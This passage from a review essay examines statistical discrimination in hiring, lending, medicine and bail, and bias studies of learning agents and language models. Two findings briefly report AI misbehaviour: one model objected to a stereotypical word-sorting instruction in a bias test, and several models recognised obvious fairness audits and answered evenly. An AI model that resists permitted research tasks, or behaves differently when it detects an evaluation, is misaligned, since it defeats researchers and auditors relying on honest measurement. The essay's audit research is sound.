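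Showing the dots first nearly halved the gap without making the guesses less accurate. The order shouldn't matter to an ideal statistician, but it mattered here because participants saw the dots before they knew which group to expect. The correction took some practice. Over all 75 rounds, the misreading shrank but didn't quite disappear, and some participants never lost it. In the original order, it persisted after dozens of rounds, even though participants saw the right answer every time.

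This gives a second reason to tell evaluators a person's group late. In the model of Bartoš and colleagues, a late reveal helps because the recruiter reads more before learning the group. In the dot game, everyone sees the dots for the same length of time, a quarter of a second, and a late reveal helps them see more accurately.

Hiding the group altogether removed nearly all of the gap. Errors were larger than in the original version, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The errors were also larger than necessary, because participants who didn't know the group trusted their impression of the dots almost completely.

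Training people to be better statisticians could widen the gap instead. Once the misreading is gone, their remaining mistake is giving the group average too little weight. Correcting that would make their guesses more accurate but would more than double the gap, to the 8.8 points in the table.

Participants who saw only one group did best. They misread the dots by less than half a point on average, and their readings were less noisy, perhaps because they expected a narrower range of scores. This would be hard to reproduce in an office, because a recruiter who reads only women's applications probably still has views about how women compare with men. Esponda and colleagues cite an experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which evaluators relied more on group stereotypes when they judged candidates separately than when they compared them side by side.

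The dot experiment also differs from real hiring because participants had exact figures for each group and immediate feedback, while employers usually have neither. In another experiment that Esponda and colleagues describe, by Mengel and Campos Mercade, participants first formed their own opinion of candidates from characteristics such as sex, then received objective statistics about them and revised their opinion too little. People trusted their own judgment too much in both experiments, but this made them rely less on group membership in the dot experiment and more in the other. The direction of the error in real hiring may therefore depend on whether the recruiter's hunch is about the person or the group.

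### Teaching managers the theory

People who hire also have views on whether judging applicants by group is acceptable, and some of these views come from economics courses. In a 2020 experiment, Tilcsik tested how learning the theory of statistical discrimination affects managers. According to a research brief from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, he recruited about 2,500 US residents with managerial experience and gave each one of four texts. One explained statistical discrimination using material from textbooks and articles, and another explained it and added criticism. The two comparison texts covered taste-based discrimination and an unrelated subject.

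The participants then answered questions about stereotypes and chose four of ten candidates to hire. They saw each candidate's first name, university, major, grades and a summary of work experience. On average, women made up 50% of the people hired by the comparison groups and 45% of those hired by participants who had read about statistical discrimination without the criticism. These participants also rated using stereotypes as more acceptable.

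Every participant had the same facts about the candidates, so a shortage of information can't explain this difference. Reading about discrimination doesn't seem to be enough to produce it either, since one of the comparison texts was about discrimination by employers who dislike a group. The theory apparently made some participants more willing to act on a stereotype, perhaps because it presents doing so as a reasonable response to missing information. In the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, employers corrected their offers after learning the groups' real averages, whereas Tilcsik's participants read a general argument for using averages and had to supply the averages themselves.

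The participants chose among invented candidates soon after reading a short text. A manager who took an economics course ten years ago may have forgotten the theory or spent those years applying it.

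## Records of human decisions under workload and missing information

Loan officers, doctors and judges decide about real people, unlike Tilcsik's managers, who chose among invented candidates. Records of their work can show how long they spent on a case, what they could have known and sometimes what happened afterward. Because nobody randomized the cases, researchers rely on chance events in office routine to separate cause from coincidence, such as which officer happens to get a loan application on a busy day.

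### Loan officers on busy days

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied 145,982 applications for retail loans at one of China's largest banks. Between April 2013 and April 2014, 92 officers at the bank's headquarters approved 34% of them. The officers could only approve or reject each application, because local branches had already set the amount and the interest rate.

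An application included a form of 10 to 20 pages, a credit report of about 10 pages, and supporting papers that could run to hundreds more. The median review took 18 minutes. Huang and colleagues calculated this from the bank's timestamps as the time between an officer's consecutive decisions, minus lunch and time off. The measure is a little rough because it includes short breaks, such as coffee breaks, in the review time.

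Officers told the researchers that they used a few easily visible facts to decide how much time to give an applicant. Two concerned social status (whether the applicant worked in the public sector, and whether they were a local resident or a migrant), and four concerned economic status (an employment certificate, an income certificate, regular pay and home ownership). Huang and colleagues weighted these facts by how well they predicted approval and split the applicants at the median. Status is not a protected attribute, though it can be a proxy for one, and some of these facts bear directly on whether a person can repay. The study examines how busy people ration their attention and doesn't test for discrimination by race or sex.

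On average, officers approved 52% of applicants with high social status and 18% of those with low social status. Credit risk could explain this gap, and the researchers used approvals to define status in the first place, so the gap is hard to interpret by itself. It is more useful to test whether the gap changes with the officer's workload, which has nothing to do with the applicant. In the model of Bartoš and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues adapt, officers with less attention to spare decide more of these cases without reading the application, rejecting low-status applicants and accepting very high-status ones.

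However, officers partly set their own pace. An officer who wants an easy day might quickly reject a stack of applications, and the records would then show a busy day with many rejections. Huang and colleagues therefore also predicted each officer's workload from the number of applications the bank's software had assigned the officer that day and over the previous three working days. Officers had no control over these assignments. The table shows the estimated change from the least busy tenth to the busiest tenth.

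| | Actual workload | Workload predicted from assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, low social status | −53% | −23% |
| Review time, high social status | −38% | −10% |
| Approval, low social status | −8.1 points | −3.6 points |
| Approval, high social status | −1.8 points (could be chance) | +4.5 points |
| Approval, low economic status | −9.9 points | −2.7 points |
| Approval, high economic status | +3.6 points (borderline) | +9.0 points |

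(The review times are changes in logarithms, which Huang and colleagues read as percentages. The exact falls in the first column are about 41% and 31%, and in the second about 20% and 9%.)

The second column, which uses predicted workload, is the better estimate of workload's effect. It shows approvals of applicants with low social status falling by about 20% of their usual rate, compared with the published headline figure of 45%. The gap between high-status and low-status applicants still widens, but more than half of the widening comes from officers approving more high-status applicants.

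Huang and colleagues attribute the extra approvals to officers quickly accepting applicants of very high status, though they expected such quick acceptances to be rare. They roughly estimate that the bank earned about 5% on a good loan and lost about 60% on a bad one, so approving a group without reading its applications would be profitable only if fewer than about 8% of its members defaulted. Their main comparison divides applicants only at the median, so it can't show whether the extra approvals went to those of very high status.

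The results were similar in a further check that counted only the applications an officer was assigned from provinces other than the applicant's. A rush of applications from another province makes the officer busier for reasons unrelated to the applicant's own credit or local economy. The bank didn't disclose how its software assigned applications, but the number assigned was unrelated to the applicants' recorded characteristics.

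The result for social status is less secure than the one for economic status. The online supplement to *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* repeats the analysis on the second half of the period alone. Busy officers again cut their review time more for applicants of low economic or social status. The approval gap by economic status widened again, but the gap by social status did not widen significantly.

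The supplement also contains some evidence on what officers skipped. When officers rejected an applicant, they had to choose from 127 reasons, some of which implied extra work, such as phoning a reference. Busy officers were less likely to have done such work before rejecting low-status applicants, but there was little or no difference for high-status ones.

The data don't include defaults, so the study can't show whether hurried decisions cost the bank money or how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

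### Doctors who test for heart attacks

Hospital records can include outcomes even for patients whom doctors decided not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such records in *Diagnosing Physician Error* to study 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The doctors had to decide whether to test each patient for a blocked artery. The definitive test is invasive, carries some risk and costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a missed blockage can kill. Doctors ordered this test or a cheaper stress test in 2.9% of visits, and about 15% of the patients they tested were later treated for a blockage.

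Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit. They then applied it to patients they had left out of the training.

A doctor who disagrees with such an algorithm may still be right, because doctors can see how ill a patient looks and usually have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity that the main algorithm lacked. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. The researchers therefore used the predictions only to select groups of patients, and judged the doctors by those groups' outcomes.

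Doctors tested many people who had little to gain. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the fifth of tests with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. The overall average of about $90,000 looks reasonable but doesn't show this difference.

Doctors also missed people who needed a test. Clinical guidelines suggest considering one when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days exceeds 2%. In the two highest-risk categories, which contained just under 1% of untested patients, 8.3% had one of these outcomes. Some of these patients may have gone untested because their doctors knew they were too frail for treatment. But doctors give an ECG to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, frail or not, so they probably didn't suspect it in patients who had no ECG. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG,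 4.3% had a serious problem or died.

Some shifts tested more than others, depending on the staff on duty, which created a natural experiment. More testing made no clear difference to patients on average. But for patients at high predicted risk, arriving during one of the shifts that tested most cut the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

To find out why doctors made these mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built models that predicted risk from different numbers of variables. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched the doctors' choices used only 49. The extra information helped predict who had a blockage, but not whom doctors would test. Doctors gave the 49 variables roughly the right weights, so their main error was to leave out other relevant variables. About three-quarters of the high-risk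 patients doctors failed to test were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-variable model understated most.

This is what we would expect from people with limited attention, though Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the evidence suggestive. The information was in the hospital's records, but reading and combining it took effort. Such simplification could hurt a group whose risk appears mostly in the details that doctors ignore, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model.

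Doctors also gave some facts too much weight. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient with chest pain than a patient with the same predicted risk but no chest pain. Chest pain is the textbook symptom of a heart attack, so this resembles the error in the dot experiment, where people saw the score they thought typical of the group. Doctors made smaller errors related to patients' demographics, testing women and older patients more than their risk justified, and Hispanic patients less.

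In a conservative simulation, the best use of tests would reduce their number by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests would go to people whom doctors don't currently test. The cost per year of life saved would fall from about $90,000 to $59,000. Simply telling doctors to test less would not achieve this. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts with the most, so they saved money by not testing patients who needed it.

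### Judges and close calls

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied an outcome test to judges in Miami and Philadelphia, comparing white and Black defendants whom the judges released but came close to detaining. If the white defendants in this group committed more misconduct before trial, that would suggest the judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

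Courts assign judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so researchers can study the close calls even though court records don't identify them. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 white defendants, and 12 of the 60 commit a new offense. A lenient judge sees a similar 100 and releases 70, of whom 16 offend. The ten extra releases produced four extra offenses, so the close calls carried a risk of about 40%. If ten extra releases of Black defendants produce only two extra offenses, their risk was 20%, and judges were jailing Black defendants who were safer than white defendants they released. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

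Arnold and colleagues found bias against Black defendants in the two cities combined, and substantially more of it among inexperienced and part-time judges. As they explain in their 2020 corrections, they consider a judge biased if accurate statistical discrimination can't fully account for the judge's decisions, so the term covers false beliefs as well as dislike.

Arnold and colleagues think the more likely cause of the bias is stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants. Judges who see fewer cases have had less chance to correct such stereotypes. The 2017 draft also reports that both Black and white judges showed the bias, which would be surprising if the cause were simple hostility. Neither fact is conclusive, because part-time judges may differ from full-time judges in their attitudes as well as their experience, and people can be prejudiced against their own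 group.

A judge could pass this test and still treat people unequally, because even accurate statistical discrimination jails some Black defendants who would have behaved just as well as white defendants the judge releases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, developed a method that includes this kind of inequality in what it measures.

For example, suppose a judge releases 68 of 100 Black defendants and 78 of 100 white ones, and 12 of the released Black defendants and 10 of the released white ones commit misconduct. Suppose also that 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones would have committed misconduct if the judge had released everybody. The judge then released 40% of the Black defendants who would commit misconduct (12 of 30) and 50% of the white ones (10 of 20). Among defendants who would not, the judge released 80% of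 the Black ones (56 of 70) and 85% of the white ones (68 of 80). The release rate for white defendants is therefore ten points higher among those who would commit misconduct and five points higher among those who would not. Averaged over all defendants, these differences account for about six points of the ten-point overall gap, and the rest comes from the difference in average risk.

The 30 and the 20 are hard to estimate because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Each judge gets a similar mix of cases, so researchers can measure how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones. They can then project that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, though the estimates depend on that projection.

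Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates in New York City was of this kind, which they call disparate impact. Both bias and statistical discrimination contributed. According to their 2020 draft, the statistical discrimination came from higher average risk among Black defendants and less precise signals of individual risk, the two routes in Phelps's model. The new method makes a finding of no bias on the older test much less reassuring, though it doesn't overturn the findings from Miami and Philadelphia. In another version of the draft, they conclude that tests of the older kind can't rule out every violation of American anti-discrimination law.

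### Hiding criminal records

Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, named after the box on job application forms that applicants tick if they have a conviction. The laws usually allow employers to check for convictions later in the hiring process. They aim to help people with records be considered at the first stage, and because a larger share of Black men have records, supporters hoped the laws would also narrow racial gaps.

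In theory, removing the box that asks about criminal records from job applications can hurt Black applicants who have no record. Suppose an employer wants to interview only people who are at least 80% likely to have no record, and believes that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have one. With the box, the employer interviews everyone who leaves it unticked. Without it, the employer interviews every white applicant, including those with records, and no Black applicants. If only 15% of Black applicants actually had a record, they would meet the employer's threshold, and the employer would be excluding them because of a false belief.

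For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At employers that had asked, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more after. Agan and Starr argue that accurate guesses about who had a record cannot explain so large a change, and that employers probably overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates.

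Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used employment surveys to compare places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They estimated that the laws lowered the employment rate of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points.

Later work has weakened that second result. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024), Burton and Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The estimated fall in employment remained about the same in the survey that Doleac and Hansen mainly used, but a much larger survey no longer showed a clear effect. Craigie's *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) found that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30%, and found no evidence of losses for young, low-skilled minority men. Rose's *Does Banning the Box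 Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (2021) found that a Seattle law had almost no effect on the employment or earnings of people with convictions.

Some of these findings are compatible. Agan and Starr measured callbacks, the stage at which the information is missing, whereas Rose measured jobs and pay. If employers in Seattle ran their checks after the interview, the law may have helped people with records get interviews but nothing more. The evidence that employers use race to guess who has a record when they can't ask is fairly strong, but how many Black men end up without work as a result is much less certain.

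### What records and experiments can each show

Researchers would struggle to run an experiment that randomly varied dozens of loan officers' workloads for a year, with the officers' bonuses at stake. An experiment with invented applicants also can't show that a hurried or mistaken judgment led to a death, or that a jailed defendant would probably have stayed out of trouble.

How much researchers can learn from the records depends on what happens to the people the decision-maker turns down. An untested patient can still have a heart attack, and the hospital may find out. A defendant in jail cannot reoffend outside it, so researchers have to use the decisions of more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the defendant had been released. The loan records lack repayment data even for approved applicants.

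Experimenters know everything the decision-maker saw because they wrote the application, but researchers who use records have to consider what the file leaves out, as the ECGs showed. Huang and colleagues also couldn't relabel a migrant's application as a local resident's, the way a name-swap test changes names, so they can't separate officers' reactions to the label from their reactions to whatever else tends to come with it. They can show that those reactions changed when the officers had less time.

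## Experiments on learning agents and language models

In experiments on software, researchers can train one program where group membership predicts behavior and another where it doesn't, build in a memory or leave it out, and then test all the programs in the same setting. This lets them see how memory and past experience affect decisions. They can't learn from bank records how loan officers would have decided if they'd had a better memory or had dealt with different borrowers in the past.

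### Choosing partners by color

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports what seems to be the first direct test of whether limits on information processing make learning programs discriminate. It starts from a simple model in which players pair up repeatedly and either cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates earns 3 points a round if their partner also cooperates and nothing if their partner defects. Players can see each other's color but can learn who cooperates only from experience.

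The model compares four policies:

1. Choose a partner by color and stay, whatever the partner does.
2. Choose by color, but leave a partner who defects and choose again by color.
3. Choose the first partner by color, watch how everyone behaves, and from then on choose only cooperators.
4. Know from the start who cooperates. (No real player could do this, but it gives an upper limit.)

If a partner chosen by color has a 50% chance of cooperating, the average total payoffs are as follows.

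| Policy | Two rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by color and stay | 3 | 12 |
| Choose by color, leave defectors | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose by color once, then by behavior | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know who cooperates | 6 | 24 |

Leaving partners who defect adds 0.75 points over two rounds and 9 over eight. If keeping track of a partner took effort equivalent to 1 point, it would be worthwhile only in the eight-round game. Watching everyone else as well adds only 1.5 more points over eight rounds.

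The researchers built a video game to see what programs would learn to do. In it, six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples, which earn them points. Before each race, the players walk around and choose partners. In the boat, a player can paddle, which works well if both do it, or flail, which is slow and takes half a point from a partner who is paddling. Every player is purple or teal and wears a four-pixel badge that identifies it for one game of two or eight races. The color is easy to use, but the badge helps only a player who can connect it with how its wearer rowed earlier.

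The programs learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. Each one trained with a community of 20 bots, players whose behavior was fixed. Ten bots were purple and ten teal, and ten always paddled and ten always flailed. Only the link between color and behavior varied, across 11 mixtures. In a balanced community, five bots of each color paddled. In the most biased ones, every bot of one color paddled and every bot of the other flailed.

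Half of the agents had a memory, a network component (an LSTM) that carries information forward from earlier in the game. The other half reacted only to the current screen, so they couldn't recognize a badge from the last race. After training, each agent played 50 test games with unfamiliar bots whose color had nothing to do with their behavior. An agent that still chose by color was using a rule that had been accurate only in training.

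### How much the agents discriminated

The researchers counted how often each agent shared a boat with a purple paddler (PP), a purple flailer (PF), a teal paddler (TP) and a teal flailer (TF), and combined the counts into a discrimination index:

index = |PP − TP| + |PF − TF| − |PP − PF| − |TP − TF|.

The first two terms measure sorting by color and the last two measure sorting by behavior. Suppose an agent's partners in 50 races are 22 purple paddlers, 20 purple flailers, 4 teal paddlers and 4 teal flailers. Its index is 18 + 16 − 2 − 0 = 32. If it had chosen 22 purple paddlers, 20 teal paddlers and 4 flailers of each color, its index would be −32. In simulations, an agent that cared only about color usually scored between 28 and 48, and one that chose at random scored between −10 and 10 in 95% of cases.

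| | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, two races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No memory, eight races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, two races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Memory, eight races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

These averages combine agents from all the training communities, including balanced ones in which color predicted nothing. In the last race, agents from balanced communities had an index slightly below zero, while those from highly biased communities always had a positive index, sometimes close to the maximum. So the average of 4.6 in the last row doesn't mean that those agents chose at random. The band from −10 to 10 applies to a single agent, and an average over dozens of agents would vary much less by chance.

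The change in the index from the first race to the last is more informative. It rose for agents without memory and fell for agents with it, as expected if memory lets agents rely on experience with a partner instead of guessing from color. But the fall was small. An agent could have tried all five other players in eight races and had three left to play with the good ones. None of the agents learned to do this reliably, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judged that all of them, with or without memory, behaved most like the first policy in the model.

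Agents trained on eight races also discriminated less than those trained on two. The researchers take this as a sign that repeated contact reduces the incentive to discriminate. That explanation fits agents with memory better than those without it, because an agent that can't remember its partners learns nothing about them by meeting them again.

Contrary to the theory, the index also rose roughly in proportion to the bias in the training community. If six of the ten purple bots paddle and four of the ten teal ones do, a player with no other information should always choose purple, just as it should if all ten purple bots paddle. The theory therefore predicts full discrimination as soon as the agent can detect any link between color and behavior. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, since only five of the 20 bots joined any one game and the better color overall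 could be the worse one in that game. The proportional response matters for efforts to fix training data, because removing half of the bias removed about half of the discrimination, whereas the theory predicts no reduction.

### Language models that form new stereotypes

The boat-race agents learned a link between color and behavior that existed in their training environment. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can form stereotypes even about groups that don't differ. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested them with a hiring game similar to the one Bai and colleagues had used to show how people explore too little.

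The model recommends people for 40 jobs in an invented city, such as lawyer, doctor, childcare aide and janitor. For each job, it chooses among four new applicants, one from each of four invented groups, and then receives feedback on whether the choice earned a point. The only information it has about each applicant is their group. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

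As in the human version of the game, an early success leads the model to choose the same group again. If a Tufa applicant does well as a lawyer and a Reku applicant does well as a janitor, the model can end up hiring Tufas as lawyers and Rekus as janitors, even though all applicants were equally good at every job.

Wu and colleagues found that language models sorted the groups more strongly than human participants did, and that newer and larger models were worse than older and smaller ones. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew. The researchers' explanation is that better models draw more precise inferences from a few past results. Newer models do better on ordinary bias tests, but those tests consist of single questions, which give a model no experience to generalize from.

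In the boat race, where memory reduced discrimination, players met the same partners again and could remember information about them as individuals. In the hiring game, every applicant is new, so a model can usefully remember only how each group has done. More processing power therefore produces a better-supported guess about the group. Most recruiters' situation is closer to the hiring game, since they rarely see the same applicant twice.

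Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the sorting. In one, they gave everyone only a 10% chance of success, so that early choices mostly failed and the model kept trying other groups. Most models then sorted less, especially if the prompt told them to reason before answering. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 on a stratification index (which rises as each group is confined to its own kind of job) when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o sorted least in this version, choosing nearly at random. But when the researchers gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o's index went back up to 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning.

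More information about each person also helped. In a version about where to settle refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The researchers assigned these details at random, so I hesitate to call this the economists' remedy of better information about individuals, although it looks similar.

A model that stops sorting refugees by ethnicity may have started sorting them by age or schooling instead, which predict success no better than ethnicity does when every refugee is equally likely to do well.

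Telling the models to be fair had a limited effect, but a bonus for variety worked much better. The bonus was 1 point for the first person from a group hired into a type of job, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. At a 90% success rate, a fifth Tufa lawyer is worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 points on average, and a first Reku lawyer 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With the bonus, nearly every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. The bonus resembles the shrinking subsidy that Komiyama and Noda proposed for firms, but it rewards the even spread itself rather than learning about a group. Its success shows that models follow a clear incentive, but is weaker evidence that too little exploration caused the problem. If groups differed in how well they suited the jobs, the bonus could also lower the number of good hires.

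A model may also have learned stereotypes from its training text. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) separates these from stereotypes formed during the simulation by giving simulated workers numbers instead of names. With numbers, models initially showed almost no preference about who should do which job, so any later stereotype had to come from the simulation. When given short descriptions of people instead, the models showed preferences from the start. Andrew He, described as a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, although the description contained nothing about his qualifications.

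### Whether more computation reduces bias

Many models can now write intermediate reasoning before they answer. This takes computation, much as careful reading takes up a recruiter's time. The amount of computation is easy to measure in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one by one.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a well-known psychological test by counting tokens instead of measuring response time. In the human version, people sort words using two keys, and most are slower when a pairing goes against a stereotype, such as men with family and women with career. Lee and Lai told five models to follow either the usual pairing or the reverse, then gave them one word at a time to sort. Four of the five generally used more tokens for the reverse pairing. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often used more for the usual pairing on race and gender,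 probably because its safety training led it to object to the stereotypical instruction.

So a counter-stereotypical case can take more computation. A system with limited computation might handle such a case worse, but the experiment doesn't test this. The models were sorting words as instructed, not judging people. They may also have used some of the extra tokens to check an odd instruction, since the test works the same way for flowers and insects.

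Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured bias in models' answers by asking them to match words such as "office" or "home" with one of two names, across 15 stereotypes. A score of 1 means that every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means no tendency either way. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for its GPT-4.1. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 without it and 0.49 with it) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times).

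If reasoning worked by replacing quick associations with careful thought, it should also have weakened associations that have nothing to do with people. Apsel and Jones tested this with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad company, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction. The models that improved may therefore have used the extra steps to notice a stereotype and avoid it, as their training had taught them to. That is useful, but it differs from learning more about an individual. (The OpenAI comparison is also between two separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning.)

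*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) links biased steps in a model's written reasoning to wrong answers and stereotyped ones. As a remedy, it proposes tracking changes in the model's answer during reasoning and treating them as a warning sign. A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to either correct a stereotype or adopt one.

### Name-swap tests on language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested language models as recruiters, using the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large US employers. They took about 6,000 real job postings and made four pairs of applications for each. The two applications in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Fourteen models then answered yes or no to each application, giving 24,024 pairs per model.

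| Model | Released | Callback rate | White lead, in points | Only white name called back | Only Black name called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |

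The one model from 2023 favored white names by about as much as the human employers had. Because it accepted nearly every applicant, the gap is easier to see among rejections, which were about a quarter more common for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of models tested.

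The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women. The largest gap was 5.8 points in favor of women, for Claude 3 Haiku, which called back about a quarter of applicants. Its impact ratio for men was therefore roughly 0.8, close to the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training, and they use only one model as an example from before it.

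Names can also affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applications in nearly 12% of pairs, but the differences canceled out in the average. Some of them may be random variation, which can occur even at settings meant to prevent it, but an applicant could still miss an interview as a result.

### When the test affects the result

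Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, callback rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%.

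The researchers also checked how small a bias their tests could detect. When they added an artificial bias of 0.50 ranking places to the triage data, their method estimated it at 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect a bias of 0.10. Extra data allowed them to rule out a sizable penalty for Black names in hiring rankings. In lending and triage rankings, their tests could have missed a penalty of the size they were looking for.

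They may have found less than Gao and colleagues partly because they used only 12 basic profiles in each field. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is a close call, and a set of 12 may include few of those.

The order of the applications seemed to matter at least as much as the names. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardized terms, this was nearly twice the largest difference between demographic groups, although the estimates are too imprecise to show which is bigger. A firm that always lists applicants alphabetically could give those early in the alphabet an advantage without anyone noticing.

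The models also identified an obvious test. When four copies of one application differed only in names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterward what the request had been for, they always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list, and they gave a similar answer in their own words 89% of the time. They did much the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show special caution about race. They volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time when the applications varied in quality, and never when shown a single application. Gao and colleagues showed applications one at a time, so test recognition is a less likely explanation for their results.

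Both teams turned reasoning off in their main runs where they could. Gao and colleagues suppressed it in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and Vohra and Ravikiran did so in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doesn't allow it. Their results may therefore not hold for a firm that uses the same models with reasoning on. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning on, a small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale, but the experiment was too small to settle much.

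### Names, labels and dialects

A name is also only one way to signal a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, past conversations and plain statements such as "User is a Black male" across 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and legal problems. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced one, and for some questions its direction depended on the cue. A model that passes a name-swap test could still treat people differently because of how they write.

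In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), eighteen models rated applicants for loans, jobs and apartments from 0 to 100, with race, gender and education stated explicitly. On average, the models rated Black applicants 0.9 to 1.6 points above white applicants with the same finances or work record, women 0.4 to 0.7 points above men, and people with degrees 1.2 to 2.1 points above people without. In hiring, white men without degrees averaged 92.7 and Black women with degrees averaged 96.4. Both scores are high, so the gap would matter mainly if a firm ranked its applicants and interviewed only the top few.

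The preference for a degree could be statistical discrimination in the everyday sense of guessing at ability from education, even though the applicant already met every essential requirement according to the job profile. The preference for Black applicants and women is harder to explain this way, unless the models treat race and gender as evidence that these applicants had to overcome more to reach the same position. Chupilkin leaves the cause open.

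Language models' answers sometimes differ from people's. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared the two using the same survey experiments. In the hiring questions, the models were less likely to choose men than women, and Llama and Mistral models were more likely to choose African Americans than white people. The human answers showed neither effect. Other preferences varied from model to model.

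Differences between models matter less if the models share the same biases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models from ten providers and found that their hiring biases were correlated. An applicant whom one human employer undervalues can try another. If ten firms each reject half of their applicants independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by every firm. If all ten firms use the same model and give it the same résumé, half of those people will be. In the study, between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants were shut out across the market, depending on their demographic group.

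### Looking for statistical discrimination itself

Name-swap tests don't isolate statistical discrimination in language models or in people. A model may favor a name because its training text suggests that people with such names do better at the job, because it has learned to imitate past hiring decisions, or because its developers trained it to avoid disadvantaging a minority. The callback counts could be the same in each case. Two of these influences could also cancel out, leaving no gap.

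A better test would use two checks from Bohren and colleagues, measuring whether the gap changes when the model is given more evidence about each applicant or accurate figures on each group.

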